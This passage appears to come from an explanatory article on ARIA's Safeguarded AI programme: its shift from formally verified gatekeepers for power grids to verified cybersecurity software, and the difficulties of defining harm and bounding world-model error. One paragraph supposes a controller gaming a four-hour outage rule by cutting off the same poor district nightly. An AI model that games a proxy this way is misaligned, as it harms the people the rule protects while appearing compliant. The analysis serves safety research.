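| Main aim | Show that powerful AI can work behind gatekeepers | Verify what AI produces, to make society more resilient |
| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids | Cybersecurity |
| Use of the £18 million | Specialised AI for the gatekeeper | Tools that any AI agents can use |
| Systems the language must describe | Continuous, random and uncertain ones | The same |

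New applications had therefore moved almost entirely to software, but the goal for the language hardly changed. ARIA left the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives as they were. Ammann still plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices once the tools mature, and her specifications still limit harm relative to doing nothing.

### Did ARIA move because software is easier to describe?

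ARIA explains the change of direction mostly in terms of time, although it looks like evidence that formal queries work best on narrow subjects. Dalrymple said that faster AI progress meant the programme had to have an effect sooner, and that results come back more quickly in information technology than in physical industries. ARIA also judged cybersecurity to be the most urgent need, because AI with dangerous capabilities had become openly available. Ammann adds that countries now seem less likely to reach an agreement in time that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

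None of these documents reports that the teams tried to describe a physical system and failed. ARIA stopped the second phase before it began, so the cancellation gives little evidence about whether the languages would have worked.

ARIA does, however, argue that software is unusually easy to specify. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), its call for cybersecurity proposals, limits this claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks made only by sending bits to a machine. Such an attack succeeds by making code do something its designers did not intend. If people can specify everything the code is allowed to do and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has no unintended behavior to exploit.

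One of ARIA's sample targets is a program that manages a private network. It must ensure that only authorised devices can learn about and reach the machines that a policy permits, even when someone replaces a key or withdraws a device's access. Unlike in a specification about harm, almost every term here refers to something inside the software. The exception is identity, because the proof assumes that whoever issues the identities gives them to the right people.

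The eight examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* show a similar contrast. When an AI system translates a program from one language to another, the specification requires the two programs to behave equivalently and the new one to lack certain kinds of security flaw. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", with no formal definition of harm.

Software is a narrower subject than the physical world, but a language that can describe arbitrary programs is still universal, so the theorems about encoding and screening apply to it in full. The advantage of software is that programs are already written in an exact language.

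Even so, much of that description is missing. ARIA notes that manuals hundreds of pages long often define a processor's behaviour only in prose, and that ambiguities emerge when two manufacturers read them differently. The restriction to pure cyber also excludes attacks that rely on tricked employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

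AI has reduced the work needed to produce the proofs. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA reports that in a more recent test on 12,504 formal specifications, general AI models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. But the models started from finished specifications. Ammann (2026) acknowledges in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system is still hard. ARIA therefore plans for an independent team to spend one week of every eight-week cycle attacking the verified software.

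### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple's formula leaves `Harmed` undefined. For a power grid, a modeller might define it as more than four hours without heating in winter, but that would omit spoiled medicine, higher bills and business closures. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague term with disputed cases, and that a robust definition of harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed model of the world.

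They also accept that a convenient substitute can fail once a system optimises for it. A controller held to the four-hour rule might cut off the same poor district for three hours and fifty minutes every night. Part of their answer is that a specification should be a condition that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no reward for pushing a score higher. But the controller may still be minimising cost, and it will then tend to find cases where the substitute is too lenient, as happens with the learned constraints in optimisation models.

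Supporters of the approach reply that a specification only has to identify states that a particular system must avoid, not capture everything people value, and that it can err on the side of caution. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that must never make an infectious virus. A model could test whether any protein encoded by the DNA can help a virus enter a human cell, and the synthesiser could refuse the order if one can. This avoids having to predict the course of an infection, which would require a model of the whole body. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, much as a narrow query language excludes some useful queries.

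Another option is to have a neural network classify situations as harmful or not and to use its output in the formula. The proof would then be exact about everything except what counts as harm. Reviewers of the specification would have to evaluate the network, just as reviewers of a Cedar policy have to evaluate an external risk score.

Social harm also raises the question of who should choose the limit of 1 in 10,000 and decide whether a small risk to many people is better than a larger risk to a few. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and is looking for ways to let the people affected deliberate and to combine their preferences. A formal specification helps because outsiders can read it and object to it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other approaches to AI safety also need some definition of what the AI should do, and often leave it less explicit.

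### What a world model leaves out

A proof about a grid says nothing about a cause of failure that the model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include an allowance for its own errors. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This allowance weakens the guarantee quickly. A controller that acts once a minute takes about 10,000 steps a week. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the formula guarantees safety for the week with a probability of only about 37%. The real probability may be much higher, since many errors do no damage. But guaranteeing a weekly risk below 1 in 10,000 this way would require an ε of about 1 in 100 million, which would be hard to establish for a model of a city.

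Supporters answer that a model can be reliable without being precise. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" may be certain even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. They also propose monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a simpler backup if events depart from the model. The proof then only has to show that, for the next few steps, the backup could still recover. Critics welcome the monitoring but see it as an admission that the proof is not a guarantee.

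Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough for planning, in which case people should be able to model it too. This does not quite follow, because a planner needs to find only one course of action that works, while a safety proof has to cover every relevant possibility. The planner's model can also be an unreadable neural network, whereas ARIA wants models that human experts can audit.

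People remain the hardest part to model. Critics have asked how anyone could write a cautious but useful model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI system to exploit it. Supporters largely concede the point and do not recommend the approach for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. They expect it to work where individual differences average out, as in electricity demand. The first thesis had already limited early applications to subjects that scientists understand and can measure and predict.

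Critics have also asked for a working demonstration instead of more papers. The cybersecurity projects, which are due to finish by the end of November 2027, could provide one for software. ARIA has cancelled the phase that was meant to provide one for physical systems.
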